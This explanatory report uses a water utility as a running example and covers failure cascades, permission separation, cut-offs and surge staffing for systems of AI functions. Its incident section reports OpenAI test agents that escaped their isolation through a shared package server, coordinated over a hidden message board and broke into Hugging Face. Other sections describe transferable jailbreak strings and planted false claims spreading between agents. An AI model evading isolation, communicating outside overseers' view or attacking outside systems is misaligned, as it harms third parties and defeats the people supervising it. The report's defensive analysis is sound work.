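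How much using models from different suppliers protects against deliberate attacks varies widely between suppliers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues built strings of text that made openly available models ignore their safety rules, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% on Anthropic's Claude. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a customer can't assume whether an attack on one supplier's model will work on another's.

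A second AI supplier also brings more software to update and another system for operators to understand. For chlorine dosing, the utility would do better to buy the second analyser first. A fixed limit that reads its own sensor and closes its own valve has little in common with an AI model, whoever supplies the model. Both can still fail together, for example if Contractor M calibrates both analysers with the same bad reference solution. Having a different technician calibrate the second analyser from a different bottle would remove that common cause.

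## Keeping one compromised function from corrupting the others

Separate sensors and suppliers protect functions from shared faults, but they don't protect a healthy function from bad data sent by a compromised one. A function is compromised if it gives wrong outputs because of a fault or an attack. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one function to others through their connections. A common cause, such as a power cut, instead makes every function fail directly.

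Suppose the water utility's demand forecasting function predicts far too little use for the next morning. The pump scheduler relies on the forecast and runs too few pumps. Pressure falls when people get up, and the leak isolation function misclassifies the drop as a burst main and requests valve closures. Only the forecast was wrong, and the other two functions worked as designed on the inputs they received.

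You can tell a cascade from a common cause by asking whether the pump scheduler would still have failed if the bad forecast had never reached it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, which are groups of AI agents whose outputs affect one another. It suggests a similar comparison, removing the interaction to see whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. The remedy depends on the answer, because a check on the forecast would have stopped this cascade but wouldn't help if the forecaster and the scheduler both failed because their cloud service went down.

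### How a failure spreads

The bad forecast spread because functions usually check only an input's form, and a wrong forecast has the same form as a right one. Language-model agents are more exposed because they exchange free text, where a false statement can be part of an otherwise sensible message.

Shared memory can preserve an error after engineers have fixed the function that wrote it. If a faulty function wrongly records in the utility's shared log that a valve is closed for repair, other functions may plan around that entry for weeks. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues point out in *CASPIAN* (2026) that such a cascade can build up gradually while each agent's behaviour looks normal, so inspecting agents one at a time can miss it.

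A compromised function can also use another's permissions. The leak isolation function can't change the chlorine dose, but it may be able to send a request to a coordinating function that can. If the coordinator checks only its own permissions, it carries out the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile content passed through several non-malicious agents until it reached one with access to a privileged tool.

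Overload can spread from one function to others even when all their data is correct. Suppose three pumps share the flow, each running at 80% of its capacity. If one stops, the other two would have to run at 120%, so their overload protection stops them too. Running each pump at no more than two-thirds of its capacity would let two carry the whole flow, but at least a third of the total capacity would normally go unused.

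### A simple spreading model

Let R be the average number of further functions that each corrupted function corrupts directly. One corrupted function then leads to R others, those lead to R<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original one, is

1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + R<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − R)

That gives 2 functions at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until there are no functions left to corrupt.

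If each function feeds three others and each of those accepts a bad input half the time, R is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Checks that catch a share *q* of the bad inputs lower R to 1.5 × (1 − *q*), so they must catch more than a third to bring R below 1.

| Share of bad inputs caught | R | Expected number of corrupted functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | No limit in the model |
| 40% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
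| 70% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Mediocre checks can therefore be worth having. Improving them from 40% to 50% cuts the expected damage by more than half, while improving them from 70% to 90% prevents the corruption of less than one function per fault.

The number of corrupted functions varies widely around the average. At R = 0.9, with three links per function, about a third of faults stop at the function where they began, but the standard deviation is about 25 functions. A utility that prepared for 10 corrupted functions would sometimes face several times that number. Even when R is above 1, a cascade can die out by chance. About 24% of faults do so at R = 1.5, so a few harmless incidents don't show that R is below 1.

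The model assumes a large network in which errors always reach fresh functions, and real networks differ in several ways.

- In a loop, two functions feed each other. The formula may count the same function twice, which exaggerates the number affected. It also misses the fact that one of the pair can corrupt the other again after a repair.
- In a small network, R can be below 1 while most of the functions fail. Take six functions in a row, each accepting a bad input 90% of the time. R is at most 0.9, yet an error in the first reaches the last 59% of the time.
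- An average conceals hubs. If one function exchanges data with nine others that have no further links, and each accepts half the bad inputs, the average R is 0.9. But a fault in the hub directly corrupts 4.5 functions on average.
- Functions exchange data repeatedly. If 5% of bad messages get past a check and are accepted, at least one of 20 gets through 64% of the time, assuming that the outcomes are independent. A fixed rule does better here, because it rejects the same bad message every time.
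- Functions that run the same model tend to accept the same bad inputs, so several links can fail together.

R is most useful for comparing designs. The utility can estimate R by feeding wrong values to copies of its functions in a simulator and counting how many other functions act on them.

### Experiments on groups of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how readily language-model agents accept each other's errors in six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted one false but plausible statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted an agent as infected if it repeated or relied on the statement, but not if it rejected it.

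In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up infected, including in some teams that had a reviewer agent. The statement spread step by step when agents worked in a chain. In star layouts, it reached everyone as soon as the central agent accepted it. When all agents could read each other's messages, it reached the whole group within three message steps.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a spreading model to the results for different layouts.

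| Layout | Chance of passing the error along a link, per round | Chance of recovering, per round | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Chain | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| All connected | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

In the fully connected layout, each link passed on the error much less often, but the many links still infected nearly every agent. Agents almost never recovered by themselves in any layout.

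In Xie and colleagues' model, an error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is the chance of passing it on, δ is the chance of recovering, and ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly errors can circulate in it. For six fully connected agents, ρ is 5 and β × ρ is 1.85, well above the δ of 0.025, so the model predicts growth. For a chain that runs only one way, ρ is zero, so the model predicts no growth even if the error travels the whole length. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

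In star layouts, an error that started at the central agent spread to 100% of agents in both frameworks tested. An error that started at an outer agent spread to 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Someone who can check only some functions should therefore check the ones whose outputs many others use.

These infection rates are probably higher than ordinary errors would produce, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final result in most settings. When they presented the same claim as official policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. The sixth framework and one in which nearly all attempts succeeded both used a star layout, so layout alone doesn't determine how far an error spreads.

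Their defence intercepts messages between the agents, splits each one into single claims and compares these with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence blocks the message and returns it to the sender for correction. If the record neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the least strict setting passes it on with a warning tag, the middle setting verifies it if it comes from a hub, and the strictest always verifies it. The table shows averages over three frameworks.

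| Defence | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Text processed per usable result (tokens) | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Claim checks, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Claim checks, verifying hubs | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Claim checks, verifying everything | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |
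| A guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 seconds |

Verifying only the hubs protected almost as well as verifying everything and took about half the processing. The guard that evaluated whole messages kept most results uncorrupted, but largely by preventing the team from finishing its work.

Detecting errors did little good unless the defence also blocked them. With blocking switched off, the strictest setting kept only 3.1% of results clean, compared with 2.2% for no defence, and used nearly five times as much processing. Venkatesh and colleagues report that their detector spots cascades with under 1% added delay, but systems like it still need something to act on their warnings.

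Some results were also weaker than the averages. In one star framework, the setting that used the fewest resources kept 58% of results clean when the false claim was presented as policy, and no setting did better than 77% when it was presented as a security fix. Verification relied on a collection of facts that Xie and colleagues built, so the defence might do worse where no such collection exists. They also didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

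### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying events from 7 to 13 July. Their counts are approximate because they analysed more than a thousand long transcripts using AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

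The tests measured how well models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, which were intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But all the agents could install software from the same internal package server. METR explains that the server wasn't designed to keep users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another and leave messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

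Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had found the board. METR counted 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

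The incident combined a common cause with a cascade. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents then passed methods and access to one another through their messages. METR concludes that together they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The board was also a hub, since every agent that found it could read what hundreds of others had posted.

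People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
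| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the package server | Responders investigated |
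| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Eight weeks passed between the first observation and the end of the tests. The monitoring tools worked, but different people saw different parts of the problem. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or realise its importance. A test of hacking ability also produces activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert of 27 June easier to dismiss.

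Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it couldn't say whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this difficulty for agents that cross organisational boundaries, where no single organisation can observe or stop the whole chain. The problem may not be rare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

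### Separating permissions

Containment starts with limiting what each function can reach. Sixty functions have 3,540 possible one-way links between them. If each needs to send data to only three others, the utility can allow those 180 links and block the rest. Each function's account should also have only the permissions its task requires. When one function sends another a request to act, the receiving function should check whether the original requester was authorized to make that request.

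That last rule requires every request to carry a trustworthy record of its origin. Yang and colleagues warn that agents can lose this record when they summarise a message or pass a task on. Someone also has to keep 60 sets of permissions up to date, and a missing permission can block a legitimate action during an emergency.

The OpenAI incident shows that separate accounts aren't enough if functions still share a service that carries information between them. OpenAI removed a shared login from new work after the package server failed late on 4 July, but agents built the main message board on 8 July using little more than the ability to install packages. The utility should therefore treat its shared log as a link between all the functions that read it, and split it so that each function can write only its own entries. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing,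 Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory and privileges may stay effective longer than filtering messages, although the survey includes no experiment comparing the two. Dividing memory also slows cooperation, because functions have to request information they could previously look up.

OpenAI now plans two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a failure in one doesn't break the isolation. Researchers will have less access as a result, because they will need case-by-case approval for live internet content.

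### Checks at the boundaries

For the links that remain, the receiving function should check each input before using it. At the water utility, simple rules can handle much of this checking. For example, demand rarely falls by half overnight, and a reservoir can't fill faster than its inlet pipe allows. A program can apply such rules in milliseconds, which suits chlorine dosing with its 4-minute window. The pump scheduler has 6 hours, so it could use a slower method like the claim checks.

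The main drawback is that the checks will wrongly reject some good data. If each of the 180 links carries a message every 10 minutes, the utility must check 1,080 messages an hour. If the checks reject 1% of them by mistake and each rejection becomes a request, operators receive about 11 requests an hour on top of their usual 30. With three operators, the share of requests that start late would rise from 1.9% to about 9%. With four, it would rise from 0.12% to 0.7%. The functions could avoid most of the extra requests by using the last good value after a single rejection and alerting an operator only if rejections continue.

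### Automatic cut-offs

If a function keeps producing bad outputs, an automatic cut-off can disconnect it before an operator has worked out what is wrong. The cut-off needs a measurable trigger, such as three rejected outputs in ten minutes or a command outside a fixed range. It should also run on separate equipment, since a compromised function might otherwise disable it.

False trips are the obvious drawback. If each of 60 cut-offs trips by mistake once every two years, the utility loses a healthy function about every 12 days. A correct trip can be more dangerous, because it can push work onto neighbouring functions and start a cascade, as with the three pumps.

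This happened on a large scale on 14 August 2003. According to the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, and the remaining lines carried more power as a result. A protective relay then disconnected another major line because the heavy load and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The relay had worked as designed, but its settings protected one line in a way that harmed the rest of the network.

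Before installing a cut-off, the utility should work out where the load will go when it trips. If the neighbours can't carry the load, it is safer to reduce it, for instance by lowering the pressure across a district, than to pass it on. Cut-offs that respond to the same measurement should also have different delays, so that the first may solve the problem before the rest act. Reducing the load means some customers get less water, and the delays keep some equipment under strain for longer.

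When the evidence is unclear, a default action can prevent a decision from being delayed. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, and it is working on tools that stop a test if nobody answers. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43. Pausing all the tests by the 30-minute mark, 12:33, would have prevented that. False alarms would cause some research to be lost, but a laboratory can accept that more easily than a water utility can accept stopped pumps.

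### Stopping one function without stopping its dependants

Engineers hesitate to stop a function that many others need, so each function should have a substitute for every input it relies on. If the demand forecast stops, the pump scheduler can use the demand from the same day last week. If the scheduler stops, simple level switches can run the pumps. A function can also keep using the last value it received, but only until a set expiry time, because a reservoir reading that has been frozen for five hours looks normal even though the reservoir may be empty.

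OpenAI had no such narrow option when it discovered the break-in. OpenAI reports that it initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment and later removed the package server from it. It is now developing tools that can stop work by agent, task or type of test.

Substitutes take time to build and usually perform less well. Last week's demand will be a wrong forecast in a heatwave, and level switches can't take advantage of cheap electricity. Substitutes also deteriorate when nobody uses them, so the utility should run each function on its substitutes for about an hour every few months.

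### Restoring from a known good state

After isolating a function, engineers have to restore it to a state from before the corruption, so they need to find out when the corruption began. The first message on OpenAI's earlier board dates from 12 May, almost eight weeks before the server's rebuild in July. An organisation that kept its backups for only a month would have had no copy from before the board existed. Older copies take up storage, and restoring one loses the good data recorded since. If the utility's last clean copy of the demand forecaster is ten days old, its engineers must check ten days of updates by hand or do without them.

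They also have to clean up everything the function wrote elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using security keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage. Removing the earlier agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI's responders eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. Jing and colleagues note that undoing changes is much harder when agents share memory than when there is only one agent. Yang and colleagues list recovery among the main unsolved problems in defending groups of agents.

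The order of restoration matters too. If engineers restore one function while three corrupted neighbours still feed it, and it accepts half of their bad inputs, the chance that one message from each will corrupt it again is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. The utility should therefore keep the links disconnected, restore the demand forecaster first, compare its output with real demand for a day, and only then reconnect the pump scheduler. Until then, the pumps run on their level switches and use more expensive electricity.

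## Preparing for many functions needing help at the same moment

Cut-offs and separate permissions limit how far a fault spreads, but people still have to deal with every function it reaches. If one cause disables many functions, they all need help from the same few operators at once, and those operators can't keep up.

### Forty requests from one lost feed

Suppose 40 of the water utility's 60 functions rely on one data feed, and it stops. All 40 send a request at the same moment. Four operators are on duty, but one is guiding a repair crew and can't break off, so three are free. Each request takes 3 minutes, so they start three immediately, three more after 3 minutes, and the next three after 6 minutes, which is past the utility's 5-minute limit. Only 6 of the 40 requests start in time, and the last one waits 39 minutes.

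Within the limit, each operator can start one request immediately and another after 3 minutes, so starting all 40 in time takes 20 operators.

This assumes that every request takes exactly 3 minutes, that the three operators react instantly, that the fourth stays busy and that nothing else happens. If handling times vary as the Erlang C formula assumes, three operators start 8 requests in time on average, which hardly changes the result. If the fourth operator is free from the start, all four together start 8 in time even with fixed handling times. But the first few requests would probably take longer than 3 minutes, because nobody would know yet what had happened.

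The 20 unaffected functions also keep sending requests. If a main bursts one minute after the feed fails, and the operators take requests in order, the leak request waits 38 minutes, but the flood does its damage within 20 minutes. The worst harm could therefore come from a function that never used the feed. Putting leaks first solves this particular problem, since an operator could then start on the burst main 2 minutes after the request arrived.

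One such outage a week would greatly increase the number of requests started late but barely change a staffing calculation based on averages. With four operators, the centre normally starts only about 6 requests a week late, and a single outage adds at least 32 more late starts. The outage's 40 requests add only 0.8% to the usual weekly total of 5,040.

### Staffing for arrivals in batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how many people a remote support centre for driverless cars needs when requests arrive in batches. In the system they considered, when a car becomes unsure, a computer simulates many ways the next few seconds could go and sends each one to a different remote operator, so that the car has an answer ready for whatever happens. One uncertain car can therefore create hundreds of small tasks at once.

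They model the centre like a reservoir behind a dam. Each batch raises the level suddenly, the operators drain it, and the staff have to be numerous enough that the level rarely exceeds their capacity. Let *n* be the number of requests in a batch, λ the number of batches per hour and μ the number of requests one operator can handle per hour. A rough staffing level is then

staff ≈ nλ/μ + z√(n(n + 1)λ/(2μ))

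The first term is the average workload. The second is a safety margin, where *z* depends on how often the centre is allowed to have no one free (2.33 for 1% of the time).

For a large centre with enough work to keep 400 people busy on average, the formula gives 447 staff if requests arrive one at a time. If the same amount of work arrives in batches of 40, it gives 611, because the safety margin above 400 has to be about 4.5 times as large. Daw and colleagues conclude that a manager who treats batches as just a higher arrival rate will always hire too few people.

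They also found that the number of staff needed grows in exact proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly than the number of batches. They estimated that drivers in Los Angeles cover 2.1 times as many miles a year as those in Minneapolis, but that supporting them would take only 1.8 times as many remote operators for the same batch size. Larger shared queues usually need proportionally fewer operators in this way. A shared outage removes that advantage because the whole fleet needs help at once, so doubling the fleet doubles both the batch and the number of people needed.

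Daw and colleagues mention disasters as another source of batches but don't model one. Their model assumes that batches arrive independently, but a stalled car can cause others to stall. They offer the simple formula as a guide to intuition, and it works poorly when batches are rare. A utility whose feed fails once a year should instead count the functions that would need help at the same moment, as in the example with 40 functions.

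### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer.

The fullest accounts are in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this sequence.

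| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
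| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire unit's route, and one is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

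The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One person spent 53 minutes on the line. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had already failed before the situation that Waymo called novel. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

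During the blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without help, or about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the other cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo says some of the stops were caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine traffic rather than dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

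The 96% shows that few cars were stuck for good, but it counts a car that waited in the road for 3 minutes the same as one that waited for 40. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Its filing doesn't give the number of requests or the response times either, so outsiders can't calculate how many more agents it would have needed.

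San Francisco counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. The city concedes that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but argues that planning for larger fleets and larger emergencies matters more than exact attribution. That is a fair argument for having a plan, since an ambulance was delayed and the hotline was jammed regardless of how many of the 1,593 stops were due to dark signals. The cause of the stops still matters for choosing a remedy, because if congestion caused most of them, teaching the cars to cross dark signals without help would prevent only a minority.

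### Why a cautious rule failed

When one car waits 20 seconds for a remote agent, the traffic behind it loses 20 seconds. Confirmation checks depend on an agent being free, which depends on how many other cars are requesting one. Waymo says it set up the checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the blackout, hundreds of cars could request confirmation at once, and each request lengthened the wait for the other cars.

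These queues grow quickly. If, for illustration, requests arrive twice as fast as agents can answer them (Waymo hasn't published the actual rate), the wait gets a minute longer every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of rides, a new request would face a 55-minute wait. The growth slows only after many cars have stopped in the road to wait, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

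In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed from pictures that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Someone has to free such cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. Smith speculated that Waymo's methods for ranking and assigning requests had made the delays worse. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, also saw a failure of operations management, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

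Stopping is therefore not a safe state for a fleet, though it often is for a single car. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but dozens stopped at intersections block ambulances and the crews sent to recover the cars. The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan created a similar problem. Smith wants a minimum standard for the condition in which a driverless car may come to rest. In his view, a car arguably doesn't belong in Level 4 if it pauses in a moving lane where a human driver wouldn't.

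### Ways to reduce the peak

The water utility can prepare for the loss of its data feed in several ways. The table shows the effect of each when three operators are free at the start, except in one row, where twenty are free.

| Preparation | Requests started within 5 minutes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 40 | 39 minutes |
| Nine more operators arrive after 15 minutes | 6 of 40 | 21 minutes |
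| Twenty operators are free from the start | 40 of 40 | 3 minutes |
| Thirty functions can run alone for an hour | 6 of the 10 urgent ones | 9 minutes for those 10 |
| No more than six functions share a feed | 6 of 6 | 3 minutes |
| One decision covers all 40 functions | The single request | None |

Once the display has grouped the 40 requests under the lost feed, an operator can switch all 40 functions to substitute data with one command. Even if that decision takes 10 minutes, it settles all 40 requests in the time three operators working through the list would have started only 12. But a wrong decision affects all 40 functions at once, so the operator should first test the switch on three or four of them, watch for a couple of minutes, and leave out any function that also reports a different fault. Some functions can't wait that long and need automatic protection anyway.

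Waymo has adopted a version of this. It can now mark a region as having lost power, so all the cars there have more context and send fewer requests about dark traffic signals.

**Early warning.** Waymo has also installed an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The utility could set a similar alert to sound at 10 requests in 5 minutes. It normally averages 2.5 in that time, and if requests arrive at random, chance alone would set off the alert about once every 12 days. A threshold of 8 would cause more than one false alert a day.

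A warning helps most when trouble builds gradually, as it did in San Francisco. An alert at 5 p.m. could have brought the suspension forward by most of an hour. An alert for the blackout itself could have come much earlier, because the first lights went dark five hours before the surge. The utility should likewise put an alarm on the feed, so it doesn't have to infer the loss from 40 requests. But if Waymo had acted on the blackout alone, it would have cancelled many rides during hours when its cars were coping.

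A **local fallback** lets a function carry on safely by itself, so it doesn't add to the queue. If 30 of the 40 functions can run on substitute data for an hour, only 10 need an operator within 5 minutes, and 5 operators, rather than 20, are enough to start them all in time. It also works when communications fail, as they might in a blackout.

Waymo is updating its cars to cross dark traffic signals more decisively when they have information about an outage. However, dropping an agent's confirmation removes a safety check and leaves the decision to the car's software. Neither of Waymo's accounts reports how often agents' answers corrected the cars, so the check's effect on safety is unclear. For cars that still have to stop, a place out of traffic is the better fallback.

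Many functions falling back at once can also cause problems. If a dozen pumps switch to their level controls and all start together, they can send a pressure surge through the pipes. The pumps therefore need staggered delays, as the cut-offs do.

**Reserve staff.** Keeping 20 seats filled around the clock would take about 84 people, compared with 17 for four seats. Most of them would be idle nearly all year. On-call staff cost much less, but if they take 15 minutes to arrive, they can help only with requests that are already late.

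Waymo has incident managers on duty day and night and over 100 specialists they can call on. It told the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a way to rank urgent problems, but SFCTA reports that the company declined to say when it would have more capacity. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone experiment on operators' waiting times and later advised the US road safety regulator, says in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

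**Limits on fleet size.** With three free operators, the utility can let at most six functions depend on the same feed if all of them need help within 5 minutes. It can stay within this limit by choosing which functions share a feed. A taxi company can't choose which cars a blackout affects, but it can limit the number of cars in an area to what it could handle if most of them needed help at once. This limit gives the company a reason to improve local fallback, since a fleet that needs less help could be larger, but it also reduces the number of rides available on ordinary days.

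A company can lower the number temporarily by withdrawing cars as an emergency develops. It has to start early, because the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service.

**Joint drills.** San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and that local agencies have had a chance to comment on. It also wants data on the number, duration and location of stops, as well as tabletop exercises (talking through a scenario) and, when an agency requests them, exercises on the road.

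Waymo had already trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training prepares a firefighter to move one car but doesn't test whether the company can answer many calls at once. (City officials and Waymo now agree that the city relies too much on emergency workers to remove the cars.) A simple drill could have exposed the problem with the hotline. The city's dispatchers could place ten calls within five minutes and time the answers. Recovery crews need a harder test than a tabletop exercise, which can't show how long they take to get through jammed streets.

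For the cars, local fallback and group decisions look more promising than extra agents, because neither requires staffing to grow in proportion to the fleet. No independent evidence yet shows how well Waymo's versions work, and the next large blackout may differ from the last. An earthquake could also cut the communications that a group decision needs. The city therefore has good reason to ask for drills as well.

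### What regulators have done

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

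The 30-second rule addresses the hotline directly, and complying with it needn't be expensive. If each of the 31 calls had lasted 3 minutes and the calls had come at random over the five hours, two people reserved for the city's dispatchers would both have been busy when only about 4% of the calls came in. In a real emergency, calls bunch together and other agencies call too, so a company would need more than two people, but still far fewer than it needs to help every car.

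The new two-minute rule makes the city's requests to leave or avoid an area binding, but it may achieve less than it seems to, because a car in gridlock can't comply. On 20 December, before the rule applied, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the area around a fire, and at 5:43 a Waymo car was fully blocking a street nearby.

The DMV can now also restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, and companies must report immobilised vehicles. Its standards for remote staff cover qualifications, permits and training. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum capacity for surges or a duty to hold joint exercises. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature in 2026, proposed deadlines for clearing a car from the road of 5 minutes if it can still drive and 30 minutes if it needs a crew or a tow truck.

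The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has been slower to take up emergency planning. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo to describe how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejects the objection as out of scope, because safe operation on the road is a matter for the DMV. Staff found Waymo's description of its procedures responsive to their questions, but the disposition doesn't mention any test of them.

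San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. In September, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rules on exemptions, suspended permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but it does not cover emergency plans. The commission can vote on the proposal no earlier than 8 October 2026, and the wider proceeding remains open.

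## Using AI to monitor AI

Drills and spare staff help once a function has alerted an operator. A function that misjudges its situation with full confidence sends no alert, and an operator who glances at its screen every 15 minutes may see nothing wrong. An *AI monitor* is an AI system that checks the behaviour of other AI systems and can stop them or alert an operator. It can examine every action, which people can't do when there are tens of thousands a day.

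AI developers already have this problem with their own agents. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. To check all of it, each staff member would have to read about three workdays of agent output every day, on top of their own work. Agents' actions also increasingly have direct effects. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or make financial transactions grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

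### What a monitor reads and what it can stop

A monitor can read an agent's commands, their results and its messages to other agents. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Monitors that read it generally catch more than those that see only actions. Other detectors measure the model's internal activity while it runs.

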